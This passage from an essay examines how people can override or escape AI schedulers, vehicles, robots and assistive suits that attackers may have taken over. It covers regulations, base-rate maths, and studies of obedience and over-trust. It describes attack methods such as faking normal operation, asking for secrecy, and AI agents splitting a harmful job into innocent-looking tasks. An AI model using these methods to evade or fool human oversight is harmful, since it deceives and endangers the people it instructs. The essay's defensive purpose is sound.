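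UN Regulation No. 157 covers more advanced lane-keeping, in which the car drives itself and the driver need not watch the road continuously. Steering past a threshold meant to exclude accidental touches also overrides this system. But the system may weaken or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. This is reasonable when a driver wakes suddenly and steers towards a lorry, but it makes the override depend on the software's assessment of the traffic, which an attacker would falsify.

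Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a control that only seems to make a difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work or a setting in which nobody takes the person's actions into account. They distinguish it from an option that is real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line for no reason. A button that people can press only during a fraction of a second may also give them no real power. The model from Chiodo and colleagues gives a more formal test for controls that do more than stop the machine. A question to a human is a "real query" only if different answers lead to different sets of possible results. If a courier presses "decline" and the app offers her the same delivery every minute until she accepts it, none of those offers is a real query.

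This affects blame as well as safety. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person without real power over a harm is not morally responsible for preventing it. By that account, a wearer who shouted "stop" at a suit whose microphone wasn't working is not responsible for what her arm did next, even if the manual allowed her to stop it.

One action is usually better than several, because the person has no time to choose between them. The action should not depend on the system it stops. For the muscle-stimulation suit, it could be pulling out a connector that the wearer can remove with either hand. Stopping is physically easier with a scheduler that only sends messages, because the worker can always put the handset down and walk away, but the difficulty is having the authority to do so.

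### A safe state to stop into

Article 14 requires a stop button "or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. It doesn't define the safe state, and no single definition would suit both recruitment software and a surgical robot. ISO 13850 is more specific. It allows a machine either to lose power immediately or to keep power until it has braked. The second option suits a heavy spindle that would otherwise keep spinning for a minute. In either case, the stop must not create new hazards.

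Both texts describe the state of the machine, but an escape rule has to account for the person. Cutting the current leaves the suit in a safe state, but the wearer may be holding a pan of hot oil that the suit was helping her lift. A warehouse worker who stops obeying the scheduler may be standing in an aisle where the scheduler is still sending automated trucks. Directive 89/391 addresses the person's safety by requiring employers to enable workers in serious, imminent and unavoidable danger to stop work or leave at once and go to a place of safety.

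The safe state also has to last. If the system can restart itself, or persuade the person to restart it, an attacker only has to wait. This is why the rule copies the manual reset from the emergency stop. The person also needs a way to carry on without the system, or stopping will not be a realistic choice. This is an everyday form of Carey and Everitt's condition of caution. A courier who distrusts the app can stop using it if they have a paper map and the customer's telephone number, but without them may not be able to get home.

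ISO 13850 treats an emergency stop as an addition to guards and other protective measures, not a substitute for them. The same should apply to an escape rule, because a wearer has to do less to stay safe in a suit that can't contract a muscle beyond a safe limit than in one that relies on her saying the right word.

### Errors, attackers and laws not yet in force

The texts differ in who may act, and also in how well they would work against an adversary.

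| Text | Who can act | What they must notice | What they can do | Use against an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers chosen by the deployer | Anomalies, or output they should not follow | Disregard, override, reverse, stop | Limited if the attack looks normal |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The person affected | A significant decision made by software alone | Demand a human, contest | Only through the organisation |
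| Platform Work Directive | The platform's overseers; workers can ask for review | A decision that seems wrong | Overseers override; workers get reasons and a reply | Slow, and only through the platform |
| ILO Conventions 155 and 193 | The worker | Imminent and serious danger to themselves | Leave | Good if the danger is visible |
| Directive 89/391 | The worker | Serious and imminent danger | Stop work, leave, avert the danger | Good if the danger is visible |
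| UN Regulations 79 and 157 | The driver | Wrong steering | Turn the wheel | Poor if the attacker controls the steering software |
| ISO 13850 | Anyone who can reach the device | A hazard | Press it | Good if the stop circuit is intact |

None of these texts requires the person to work out whether the system is malicious. But several assume that whatever connects the person to the stop has not been tampered with. Article 14 of the AI Act covers risks from intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Act covers hacking separately, in Article 15's cybersecurity requirement, and the UN does the same for cars in Regulation No. 155. This split makes sense for engineers, but it means nobody has to check whether the override still works after the security has failed. For instance, the force limit on the steering wheel offers no protection if software enforces it and an attacker has replaced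 that software.

The European Union's platform directive requires platforms to give workers a way to communicate privately with each other, and bars platforms from monitoring it. Couriers who can talk to each other may well discover that the app is sending several of them to the same dangerous address. But the directive has a similar weakness, because it lets platforms provide this channel through their own digital infrastructure, where an intruder could read or block the messages. A group chat on an unrelated service would be a better check.

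Some of these protections don't apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The National Law Review reports that AI used in employment is in the first group, and that an amending regulation postponed the rules for it from 2 August 2026. Even then, not every system will have to have a stop button, because Article 14 requires its measures only "as appropriate and proportionate". Sterz and colleagues conclude that each system will need its own assessment and that courts will have to work out what counts as effective oversight.

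EU states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. By Human Rights Watch's count in late November, only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, and eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft. The Hungarian news site 444 also counted Lithuania in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). It reported that about ten more states had finished consultations or published plans, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", The Brussels Times reported in *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*.

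The delay matters to individual workers because a directive binds governments, so a courier in a state that has not put it into national law generally can't enforce it in court against a private platform. The Commission can take the state to court, and Human Rights Watch notes that Germany had to pay €34 million in 2025 for delays with a different directive. But that won't help a courier who has to decide about an order right away. Convention 193 likewise binds only the states that ratify it.

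### Redrafting a rule for a worker under an AI scheduler

Many people outside platform work also take instructions from software. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* cites an OECD survey of 6,047 managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% of the managers worked in firms that used at least one algorithmic tool for managing staff, such as software that allocates tasks or schedules. The average for the European countries surveyed was 79%.

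Suppose an AI scheduler in a warehouse sends each worker their next task through a handset. The staff manual contains the sentence "The user may override the system at any time." The worker may not be the user, since the employer bought the software. If she is, she still doesn't know whether refusing a task will lower her rating, or whether pressing "skip" on the handset does anything. A replacement might read as follows.

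1. You may stop following the scheduler at any time. You must stop if it tells you to do something that you reasonably believe puts you or anyone else in serious danger, to enter a closed area or remove a guard, to work past a break or finishing time on your printed shift card, or to hide an instruction from a colleague or the shift lead.
2. You do not need permission. The company will not reduce your pay, rating or future shifts because you stopped, even if the scheduler turns out to have been right. If the company believes that you stopped in bad faith, a manager has to prove it.
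3. To stop, put the handset down and walk to the nearest yellow area. If you are using a machine, press its red stop button first. You do not have to answer the scheduler, and no message on the handset cancels your stop.
4. Stay in the yellow area, where automated trucks cannot go, until the shift lead comes to you. Tell the shift lead in person what happened. You can then work from the printed task list. You return to the scheduler only when you and the shift lead have agreed to it face to face.

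The first clause combines a general permission with a few fixed triggers, which the worker can check by looking at the shift card or the door, without asking the scheduler. The last trigger is a request for secrecy, because an attacker would often need secrecy and a scheduler that is working properly hardly ever does. These triggers would cause some false stops, for example when the scheduler offers voluntary overtime. A false stop loses a few minutes of work, which is minor compared with an injury, and the employer can reduce that loss by having the shift lead correct the card by hand.

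The burden of proof in the second clause is taken from the Platform Work Directive and extended from complaints to stopping. Some people will probably use the rule to get out of work, but making workers justify each stop would bring back the problem of the report that nobody wants to file. A manager can deal with someone who stops every afternoon at four without making everyone else hesitate to stop.

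The third clause passes the test for pseudo-options as long as the scheduler acts only through the worker. If the scheduler also runs the conveyor, walking away leaves the conveyor moving, and the worker needs a stop button that the scheduler's software can't disable. The yellow area in the fourth clause also needs protection that software can't disable. Painted lines won't stop a truck that an attacker is steering, so the area should have a physical barrier.

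The face-to-face restart protects against an intruder who imitates the shift lead on the handset. It also gives the company the worker's account of a dangerous order. Once the high-risk rules apply, a deployer must suspend use of its AI system and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used according to the instructions. The worker's account could be that reason.

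The redraft protects the worker much less if the employer is the adversary, because the employer prints the shift card and appoints the shift lead. The employer could lengthen the hours on the card or tell the shift lead to send everyone straight back to work. The worker would then have to rely on the right to leave serious danger, which comes from outside the company, and on someone who holds a copy of the original card, such as a union representative or a labour inspector.

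## Recognising that the system has turned against you

The warehouse worker's new rule lists a few events that she can recognise at once, such as an order to enter a closed area. She has to spot any other attack herself. Under the rule, she must stop when she reasonably believes that someone is in serious danger, but something first has to make her believe it. If attacks are rare, nearly all her suspicions will be wrong, even if she is very good at spotting attacks.

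### Why most suspicions are false alarms

Signal detection theory is the standard way to describe how people pick out an event from a background that resembles it. In this case, suspecting a malicious instruction is a hit, letting one pass is a miss, and suspecting a sound instruction is a false alarm. A person's threshold is how strong the evidence has to be before they become suspicious. Lowering it produces more hits but also more false alarms. To get more hits without more false alarms, the person needs better evidence or more skill in reading it.

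Suppose that 1 instruction in 1,000 is malicious, and that the worker suspects 90% of the malicious ones and 5% of the rest. Over 100,000 instructions, the worker would suspect 90 of the 100 malicious ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 others.

| | Malicious | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker is suspicious | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Worker is not suspicious | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

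Fewer than 2 in 100 of her suspicions are right:

$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{suspicious}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 0.018$$

Most of her alarms are false because there are 999 sound instructions for every malicious one, not because she is careless. Even a small error rate on the sound instructions produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

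She could demand stronger evidence before becoming suspicious, but she would then miss more malicious instructions. In the usual textbook model, the strength of the evidence follows one bell curve for sound instructions and another of the same width for malicious ones. If she raised her threshold until half her suspicions were right, the share of malicious instructions she detects would fall from 90% to about 31%.

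A suspicion that is probably wrong can still be worth acting on. In the earlier break-even calculation, a sound run counted as a gain of 1 and an unstopped attack as a loss of 1000. With those values, stopping at every suspicion would be well worthwhile, because it would lose about 55 sound instructions for each attack it prevented. It would not be worthwhile if each stop halted a whole production line.

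The worker's own experience, however, will mislead her. If she gets 50 instructions a day, she will have two or three false alarms a day and a hit about once a month. She finds out about the false alarms quickly because she stops and checks, but she may never find out about a miss. So she learns that her suspicions are usually wrong and mistakenly concludes that she can safely ignore them. An attacker can speed this up by causing harmless oddities for a few weeks before doing anything harmful.

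### Operators who had learned to press "proceed"

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, is the best-known case of people learning to dismiss warnings. Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) counts six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries.

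MIT's *The Operator Interface* explains that the machine could shut down in two ways when it detected an error. After a "treatment suspend", the operator had to reset the whole machine. After a "treatment pause", which counted as less serious, the operator only had to press the "P" key, for "proceed". Lecture slides from Hebrew University report up to 40 pauses a day. The error messages were cryptic, such as "malfunction 54", and the operators came to believe that such errors did not endanger patients.

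In signal detection terms, the machine had a very low threshold for issuing warnings, so the operators set a high threshold for acting on them. This was reasonable because the warnings rarely indicated a real problem and didn't identify what it was. Operators could proceed with one key press, whereas investigating meant interrupting the day's treatments.

The operators also lost a check before treatment began. They had complained that entering the treatment plan took too long, so the manufacturer let them press the return key to copy data from the treatment site instead of retyping it. Retyping might have exposed a discrepancy, but copied data matches the original even when the original is wrong. According to MIT, this change contributed to several of the accidents.

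This evidence comes from accidents, so it doesn't show how often operators pressed "P" when they should have investigated, or how often pausing protected a patient. The figure of 40 comes from teaching material and may describe an unusually bad day. The operators were also supervisors, but the machine acted on the patient, who had no key to press.

### Looking straight at the danger

A Therac-25 operator had only a code on a screen to warn of danger. Drivers on a Swedish test track could see the danger much more clearly, but over a quarter of them still hit the obstacle.

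*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments in which 106 drivers used a car that steered and braked itself very reliably but needed supervision. After 30 minutes, the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of the 76 drivers in the relevant tests, 21 (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it.

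*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) gives more detail about the same 76 drivers. The stationary car was a balloon, and a safety driver in the back seat stood in for the automation. All the drivers received instructions beforehand, and 60 of them had classroom training. They had a clear escape rule and knew when to use it, because the experimenters had told them that the system had limits, for example with objects in the lane, and that they could steer or brake at any time.

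The object first came into view about 11 seconds before the participants' car would reach it. The car ahead then hid it again until about 3 seconds before impact. The participants' car neither braked nor warned them.

Reminders got drivers to watch the road and hold the wheel, but did not prevent the crashes. Drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel responded no sooner than the others. Of those who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act, and 77% said that they had realised too late, or not at all, that they needed to act. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed. The drivers who crashed had seen the bag but had not recognised it as a reason to take over.

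The role of trust is less certain than these figures suggest, because the drivers rated their trust after the event. Someone who has just driven into a balloon may well conclude that they must have trusted the car. Volvo's researchers ran the tests, so some drivers may also have assumed that the company would not let one of its cars hit anything.

There is also evidence that attention mattered. A later analysis, which Pipkorn and colleagues summarise, found that 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the previous half hour. Looking at the object in the last few seconds may not make up for having lost track of the drive. The tests show that a driver can be watching at the critical moment and still not understand what is happening, but they don't show that watching is useless.

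*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, supports the same distinction. In Level 2 driving, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. Drivers in the study began to steer or brake significantly later with the automation than without it, although the automation had no consistent effect on how soon they first looked at a hazard.

The test-track drivers had close to the best conditions that someone facing an attacker could hope for. They saw the bag through a windscreen, which no hacker can alter, and it was in the middle of the lane. Even so, half an hour of good performance led many of them to trust the car too much. A hijacked system could perform well for months before acting against its user. That would raise the amount of evidence the person needs before stepping in, just as repeated false alarms would.

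### Adopting an answer instead of checking it

When the system answers a question, the person can sometimes check the answer by working it out alone, but many people don't. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny.

The three experiments had 1,372 participants, including a small additional online sample. Everyone answered seven puzzles that have tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot or ignore it. On each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

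In the first experiment, of 359 participants, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to it got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was not. They opened it on slightly more than half the puzzles, and when they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time. People with access rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those working alone, and their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose.

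The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. The third paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. The results of all three experiments are below, where a hit means rejecting a wrong answer from the chatbot and a false alarm means rejecting a right one.

| Condition | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20% | 7% |
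| Second, no time limit | 25% | 20% |
| Second, 30 seconds | 28% | 33% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 20% | 12% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 42% | 8% |

Under time pressure, people rejected the chatbot's right answers at least as often as its wrong ones, although the difference between the timed and untimed groups was not statistically reliable. Payment and feedback led people to reject more wrong answers and fewer right ones, so they became better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Even so, they followed the chatbot in most cases where it was wrong.

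The 80% figure probably overstates how much people surrendered. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of unaided, and people without the chatbot got more than half the puzzles wrong. Some of those who "followed" the chatbot must therefore have agreed with it already. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm done by the wrong advice. That is still a serious effect, especially as the chatbot was wrong about half the time. People who miss so many errors when errors are common are unlikely to do better when they are rare.

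Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where Shaw and Nave work, presents AI as a third mode of thinking that is as influential as intuition and deliberation. Shaw and Nave's seven puzzles, with little at stake, can't establish that much. They acknowledge that the puzzles test one particular kind of reasoning, and that people may learn to trust an AI either more or less through repeated daily use. Resistance to wrong answers also varied considerably, and was higher among people who scored higher on a short intelligence test and lower among those who trusted AI more. In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or never, and they did about as well as people without it.

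The full title of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) adds that this happens even when the advice is wrong and "accuracy is incentivized". If the paper is right, a ready answer can remove the doubt that would have made someone check.

An attacker would also withhold the kind of feedback that participants got in the third experiment, which came from the experimenters, not the chatbot, straight after each answer. A courier whose app sends her to a dangerous address gets no such feedback, and any confirmation from the app that she was right would be worthless. Because participants got payment and feedback together, the experiment can't show how much either would have helped alone. Designers should therefore not assume that motivating people to be careful will be enough.

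### Movements that feel like one's own

When a machine moves someone's body, the movement often feels wrong to her because she did not make it. This feeling might seem a better warning than any display. Nishida, Kasahara and Lopes (2019) write in *Demonstrating preemptive reaction* that devices that speed up people's reactions with electrical muscle stimulation or an exoskeleton typically remove the "sense of agency", the feeling of causing a movement oneself. Losing it is unpleasant, but it helps an escape rule work because the user can feel that something else is moving her arm.

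In *Preemptive Action* (2019), the same researchers, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes, found a way to keep people feeling that they had started the movement themselves. They started the stimulation shortly before the person would have moved anyway. In the demonstration that Nishida and colleagues describe, the current came 160 milliseconds after a visual signal and made people react 80 milliseconds faster. According to Sony CSL, one of the laboratories involved, people kept this feeling as long as they and the system made the same movement.

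The stimulation has to be timed for the individual. *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding* explains that this kind of work sets the timing from earlier measurements of each user's reaction time and sense of agency. An attacker would therefore need those measurements, but a device that uses the method has to store them or something derived from them.

None of this shows that people would accept a movement they never intended. The effect depends on the person and the machine doing the same thing, and a wearer whose arm suddenly swung towards a bystander would almost certainly feel that she had not moved it. The danger is that the suit will make a movement she does intend, but too early or too hard. Suppose she is at a mitre saw, about to lower the blade once her other hand is clear. If the suit starts the movement slightly early, she may think she was careless.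 She would then have no reason to stop the suit, and might even want more help from it next time.

Devices may get better at making assisted movements feel like the user's own. In *Primed Action*, Tanaka, Mathews and Lopes (2025) speed up reactions with magnetic stimulation of the brain that is too weak to cause a movement by itself. They found that this preserved more of the sense of agency than muscle stimulation did. That is an improvement for the user, but the more a device's help feels like her own action, the less she can rely on feeling to detect an attack.

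A simple remedy for a muscle-stimulation suit would be a light or buzzer on the electrode wires that comes on whenever current flows, with no software in between. The wearer could then tell whether the suit had a part in a movement, which her sense of agency may get wrong. She still couldn't tell from the signal whether the movement was harmful.

### Harmless pieces of a harmful job

Someone who runs errands for an AI agent fully controls her own movements and usually understands each instruction perfectly, but she may not know what the errand is for.

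RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for tasks. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 tasks publicly visible there on 20 February. Of these, 99 had been posted through channels meant for software, although a human may have been behind some of them. Workers had no reliable way to tell whether a person or an AI agent had posted a task, because the platform labelled the poster as "human" on 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 posted through software channels.

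Some tasks were clearly suspicious, such as one that offered $60 an hour to someone who would pose as another person in job interviews and daily meetings, with "discretion and confidentiality at all times". Others looked ordinary, such as seven tasks posted by an automated system that asked workers to phone a public library, confirm details such as its opening hours, and send the result to an address where software would collect it.

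The library calls may well have been innocent, and a worker would have no reason to refuse them. But someone planning a burglary could use the same task to find out when a building is empty. Mehta and Deshkumar also describe how a fraudster could split a job between two people. One worker opens verified accounts and another uses them to pose as a professional, and neither needs to know that the other exists. Even conscientious workers who read every instruction carefully would not be protected, because the harm comes from combining the two tasks and neither worker sees the combination.

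A platform can see more of an account's activity than any one worker can. Among the accounts connected through an AI tool interface, the most active posted 20 tasks under three different names, typically 28 seconds apart. A worker who accepted one of these tasks would see only that task and the name it was posted under.

Mehta and Deshkumar tested whether simple screening could catch the abuse. Two people independently labelled every task as security-relevant or not, then discussed their disagreements. The researchers then wrote seven rules based on signs such as requests to create accounts, contact outside the platform, or many vacancies at a low price. Together the rules flagged all 51 tasks labelled security-relevant and one other.

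These results are much better than we should expect elsewhere. The researchers wrote the rules after labelling the tasks and tested them on the same tasks. They say that this order prevents circularity, but while it kept the rules from influencing the original labels, they could still have fitted the rules to those labels. The rules also had some influence on the final labels, because two borderline tasks counted as abusive only after the rules had flagged them and the labellers had looked again.

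Some of the figures also don't agree. The paper's six classes of abuse contain 35 tasks in total, not 51, and two tasks appear in two classes each. In the text, the rule about outside contact is the broadest, with 18 flags, but in the results table the rule about vacancies and price has 35. The total number of applications is 50,953 in one place and 29,953 in another. Screening may still be useful, but these discrepancies make the exact success rate unreliable.

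About one task in six was labelled abusive, and this high base rate made it easy for most flags to be right. The rules wrongly flagged 1 of the 252 other tasks. If only 1 task in 1,000 were abusive, and the rules still caught every abusive task with the same rate of false alarms, about 20% of the flags would be right. That would still be far better than the worker's 2%, and a platform could reasonably have a person check every flag.

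A more basic difficulty is that the labellers read the same descriptions as the workers. They could judge whether a task looked abusive, but not what its poster would do with the result. If a harmful fragment looked innocent, they would have labelled it innocent, and the rules would have been scored as correct for ignoring it. The test therefore shows that crude abuse is easy to find, but provides little evidence about plans deliberately split into ordinary-looking tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar themselves call the rules a minimum, since a careful poster could rephrase a request or spread the vacancies over several tasks.

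One result is relevant to the warehouse rule, which tells the worker to stop if the scheduler asks for secrecy. The screening rule for confidentiality or impersonation flagged two tasks, and both were labelled abusive. Two cases are weak evidence, but a worker can at least recognise a request for secrecy without knowing the rest of the plan.

### Evidence that the system cannot alter

Attention helps only if an attack looks different from normal operation. A fault usually does look different somewhere, because nobody is trying to hide it. An attacker who controls everything the person sees and hears can try to make the two look identical, and if this succeeds,

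$$P(\text{suspicious} \mid \text{attack}) = P(\text{suspicious} \mid \text{no attack})$$

If attacks look the same as sound instructions on the handset, the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold. A worker who suspects 5% of sound instructions will catch 5% of the attacks, by chance. To catch 90% of the attacks, she would have to reject 90% of all instructions. Training her to study the handset more closely would not change this, because it shows nothing that distinguishes the two.

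Few attackers will imitate perfectly, so an attentive person can still catch the careless ones. But a designer can't count on attackers being careless, and the only general remedy is evidence from a source the attacker doesn't control. For example, a courier can ring the customer on the number printed on the parcel, and a warehouse worker can read the gauge on the door of the chemical store.

Such a source also makes ordinary suspicions much more useful. Suppose the worker in the first example checks each of her 5,085 suspicions against a source that identifies 80% of real attacks and wrongly flags 1% of sound instructions. The check flags 72 attacks and about 50 sound instructions, so about 59% of the flagged suspicions are right, compared with under 2% of her original ones. It also misses 18 of the attacks she had suspected, so where the possible harm is grave she should stop first and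 use the check to decide whether to start again.

A second source helps only if it is independent of the attacker, and often it isn't. Two screens that read the same database will show the same false entry. A colleague who follows the same app may confirm its instruction in good faith. The Therac-25 operators' copied data also wasn't an independent check, though no attacker was involved. It is safest to trace each source to its origin and check whether one intruder could alter both.

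When an attack gives no sign, the worker can't rely on suspicion to tell her when to check, so the rule has to specify when. It could require her to check every instruction that might cause irreversible harm, such as one to enter the chemical store, and a random sample of the rest. The dangerous instructions need a check every time because randomly checking one instruction in ten would catch only about 8% of hidden attacks if the source exposes 80% of those she checks.

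For workers on a marketplace like RentAHuman, checking a single instruction may not be enough, because the library does exist and does want people to know its opening hours. Independent evidence about the other parts of the job would be more useful. Workers could find some of it by comparing tasks through a channel the platform doesn't run, and the platform could look for tasks that make sense only together. If the platform is itself the adversary, or the workers never find each other, a person may carry out their part of the plan without ever having a reason to stop.

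## Refusing a machine's instruction

A person can be fairly sure that an instruction is wrong and still carry it out. Most of the test-track drivers who hit the obstacle had not realised that they needed to act. By contrast, people in the best-known obedience experiments could hear the pain they believed they were causing, and many trembled or stuttered but still pressed the next switch.

### Permission that few people used

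The psychologist Stanley Milgram ran these experiments at Yale University in the early 1960s. Uzelac and Yang describe the procedure in *Obedience to Authority*. A volunteer tested the memory of a "learner" in the next room and gave him a shock for each mistake, moving up one switch at a time from 15 volts to 450. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. If the volunteer hesitated, the experimenter replied with up to four set phrases, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". In the baseline version, 65% of volunteers continued to 450 volts, even after the learner had protested and then gone silent.

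Across Milgram's variations, the share of volunteers who went to the end ranged from 0% to 92.5%, so it depended heavily on details that a designer might be able to change. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth went to the end, and some secretly gave weaker shocks than he had ordered. When two other "teachers", both actors, refused to continue, 4 of 40 volunteers went to the end. When two experimenters gave contradictory orders, no volunteers went to the end.

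A warehouse worker should find it easier to disobey a handset than a person standing behind her, just as Milgram's volunteers disobeyed more often when the experimenter gave orders by telephone instead of in the room. But if the handset reports her location, she can't quietly pretend to comply, as some of those volunteers did.

Seeing other people refuse is a less reliable prompt to disobey than Milgram's result suggests. In a partial replication that the psychologist Jerry Burger published in 2009, volunteers who saw one actor refuse obeyed as often as those who didn't. Milgram used two refusers, which may explain the difference, but a designer shouldn't count on one colleague's refusal to lead others to refuse.

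Disagreement between authorities looks more useful. If a shift lead can say "stop" with as much authority as the scheduler, the worker can stop by following the shift lead's order instead of having to defy the only order she has. An attacker could also fake the shift lead's voice, but the warehouse rule requires restarts to be authorized face to face, so the fake voice could stop the work but not restart it.

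Modern versions of the experiment also include an explicit escape rule. Grzyb and Doliński (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, paid their 80 volunteers in advance and told them at least three times, once in writing, that they could withdraw at any time and keep the money. For ethical reasons, the researchers ended the session after the tenth switch, at 150 volts. In the standard version, 36 of 40 people still pressed all ten switches, although the learner's cries of pain grew louder each time. Many workers don't have such clear permission to stop without losing money.

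### Why they carried on

Milgram attributed obedience to an "agentic state", in which a person stops feeling responsible for their actions and sees themselves as the instrument of someone else's wishes. A rival explanation, "engaged followership", is that the volunteers identified with the experimenter and continued because they believed in the scientific work.

Uzelac and Yang favour engaged followership. Many of Milgram's volunteers tried to help the learner by stressing the right answer, which a mere instrument would have no reason to do. A meta-analysis found that obedience depended most on how legitimate the science seemed. Later work found that people became less willing to continue as the experimenter's phrases became more forceful, but appeals to the value of the research kept them going.

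Grzyb and Doliński defend Milgram's agentic state. They argue that a polite request from an authority still works as an order, and that "you have no other choice" provoked refusals because it broke the promise that volunteers could leave. They also cite an experiment in which people obeyed just as much when the researchers presented the study as a commercial marketing test, which is hard to explain by loyalty to science. But the agentic state has trouble explaining another result. When Milgram's volunteers later divided responsibility for the learner's suffering, those who had fully obeyed assigned the experimenter only slightly more than they assigned themselves. Grzyb and Doliński reply that people may blame themselves more afterwards than they did at the time.

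If people obey because they have handed over responsibility, an escape rule should return it to them, for example by stating that the worker, not the scheduler, decides whether it is safe to enter the chemical store. Grzyb and Doliński tested something similar by having half of their volunteers teach the learner before testing him, so that his mistakes would feel partly like their own. Nine of these 40 refused to finish, compared with four of the other 40. The researchers think the difference is real, but it was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from slightly lower odds of refusing to odds nine times as high. The evidence is stronger that those who had taught the learner hesitated more, because the experimenter had to prompt them more often.

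If people obey because they believe in the work, reminding them that they are responsible may not help much. A courier carrying medicine may follow a bad instruction because she feels responsible for the patient. The rule should present stopping as part of doing the job well, and the message should come from the employer she identifies with. Her loyalty can lead her to obey a hijacked system as long as she thinks it still serves the employer.

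Another, more ordinary explanation is that people dread telling someone to his face that they won't go on. Grzyb and Doliński cite an analysis by Künstler (2024) that sorts Milgram's conditions by whether stopping meant starting an open clash with the experimenter. An average of about 55% of volunteers went to the end in conditions where it did, compared with about 11% where it didn't. The conditions differed in other ways too, so confrontation may not account for the whole gap. But the gap is large, and rules can easily be written to avoid confrontation. The redrafted warehouse rule does this by telling the worker to put the handset down and walk to the yellow area without answering.

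A designer doesn't have to settle the dispute, because one rule can give the worker responsibility, describe stopping as good work and let her stop without arguing. But a rule that tells people to watch for threatening or bullying messages would miss the polite ones, which kept more of the volunteers in the experiments going.

### When a robot gives the orders

In *Obedience to robot*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) had a humanoid robot act as the experimenter for 20 volunteers and a human professor do so for another 20, again with ten switches. Two people in each group withdrew. According to Science in Poland, those under the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth switches, and those under the robot both stopped at the eighth.

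The results are identical but imprecise, because with 2 refusals among 20 people, the true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. A robot could be about 20 percentage points better or worse than a professor at getting people to obey, and a study this small could easily fail to detect the difference. The results do make it very unlikely that people simply ignore a robot's orders. If half of all volunteers would refuse a robot, the chance of two or fewer refusals among 20 would be about 1 in 5,000.

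It is harder to tell whom the volunteers were obeying. The university had invited them, and the robot followed the researchers' script, so a volunteer could reasonably assume that someone competent had approved every shock. Some drivers on Volvo's test track may have made a similar assumption about the car. An experiment could separate trust in the robot from trust in the researchers only if the robot visibly contradicted the researchers, for example by ordering an eighth shock after the professor had said to stop at five.

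This problem does make the experiment more realistic in one way. A worker with a hijacked handset also believes that the instructions come from a competent organisation, so an attacker who takes over the handset gains the employer's authority. The robot study may therefore be better evidence about a hidden attack than about a machine that openly acts against its owner.

In Milgram's design, the person who obeys hurts someone else, but Robinette and colleagues (2016) studied people who had reason to fear for themselves. A robot guided each participant through a building, and the researchers then set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot in the emergency, although half had seen it guide people badly a few minutes earlier. Because the sample was small, the true refusal rate in that situation could still be around one in ten.

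Science in Poland reports that most people followed the robot even when it chose a dark room with no visible exit. Robinette and colleagues claimed only that most people in this small follow-up test did not leave by the way they had come in. That group would include anyone who stood beside the robot and waited. Some participants may also have doubted that a fire would break out during an experiment, or assumed that the researchers were watching.

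Konrad Maj, one of the researchers on the Polish robot study, suggests programming robots to warn people that robots can make mistakes. This is sensible for an honest robot, but half of Robinette and colleagues' participants had seen the robot make a mistake, which should be more convincing than a warning. A malicious system would omit the warning or use it to make its earlier odd behaviour seem normal.

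A later study by Maj, Grzyb and others measured something different, obedience on a tedious task, and seems to show that people obey robots less than humans. Participants changed the extensions of computer files one after another, and the supervisor encouraged them to go on if they paused for more than ten seconds. SWPS University, where the researchers work, reports 63% obedience to a robot and 75% to a human. People changed an average of 224 files under the robot and 355 under the human.

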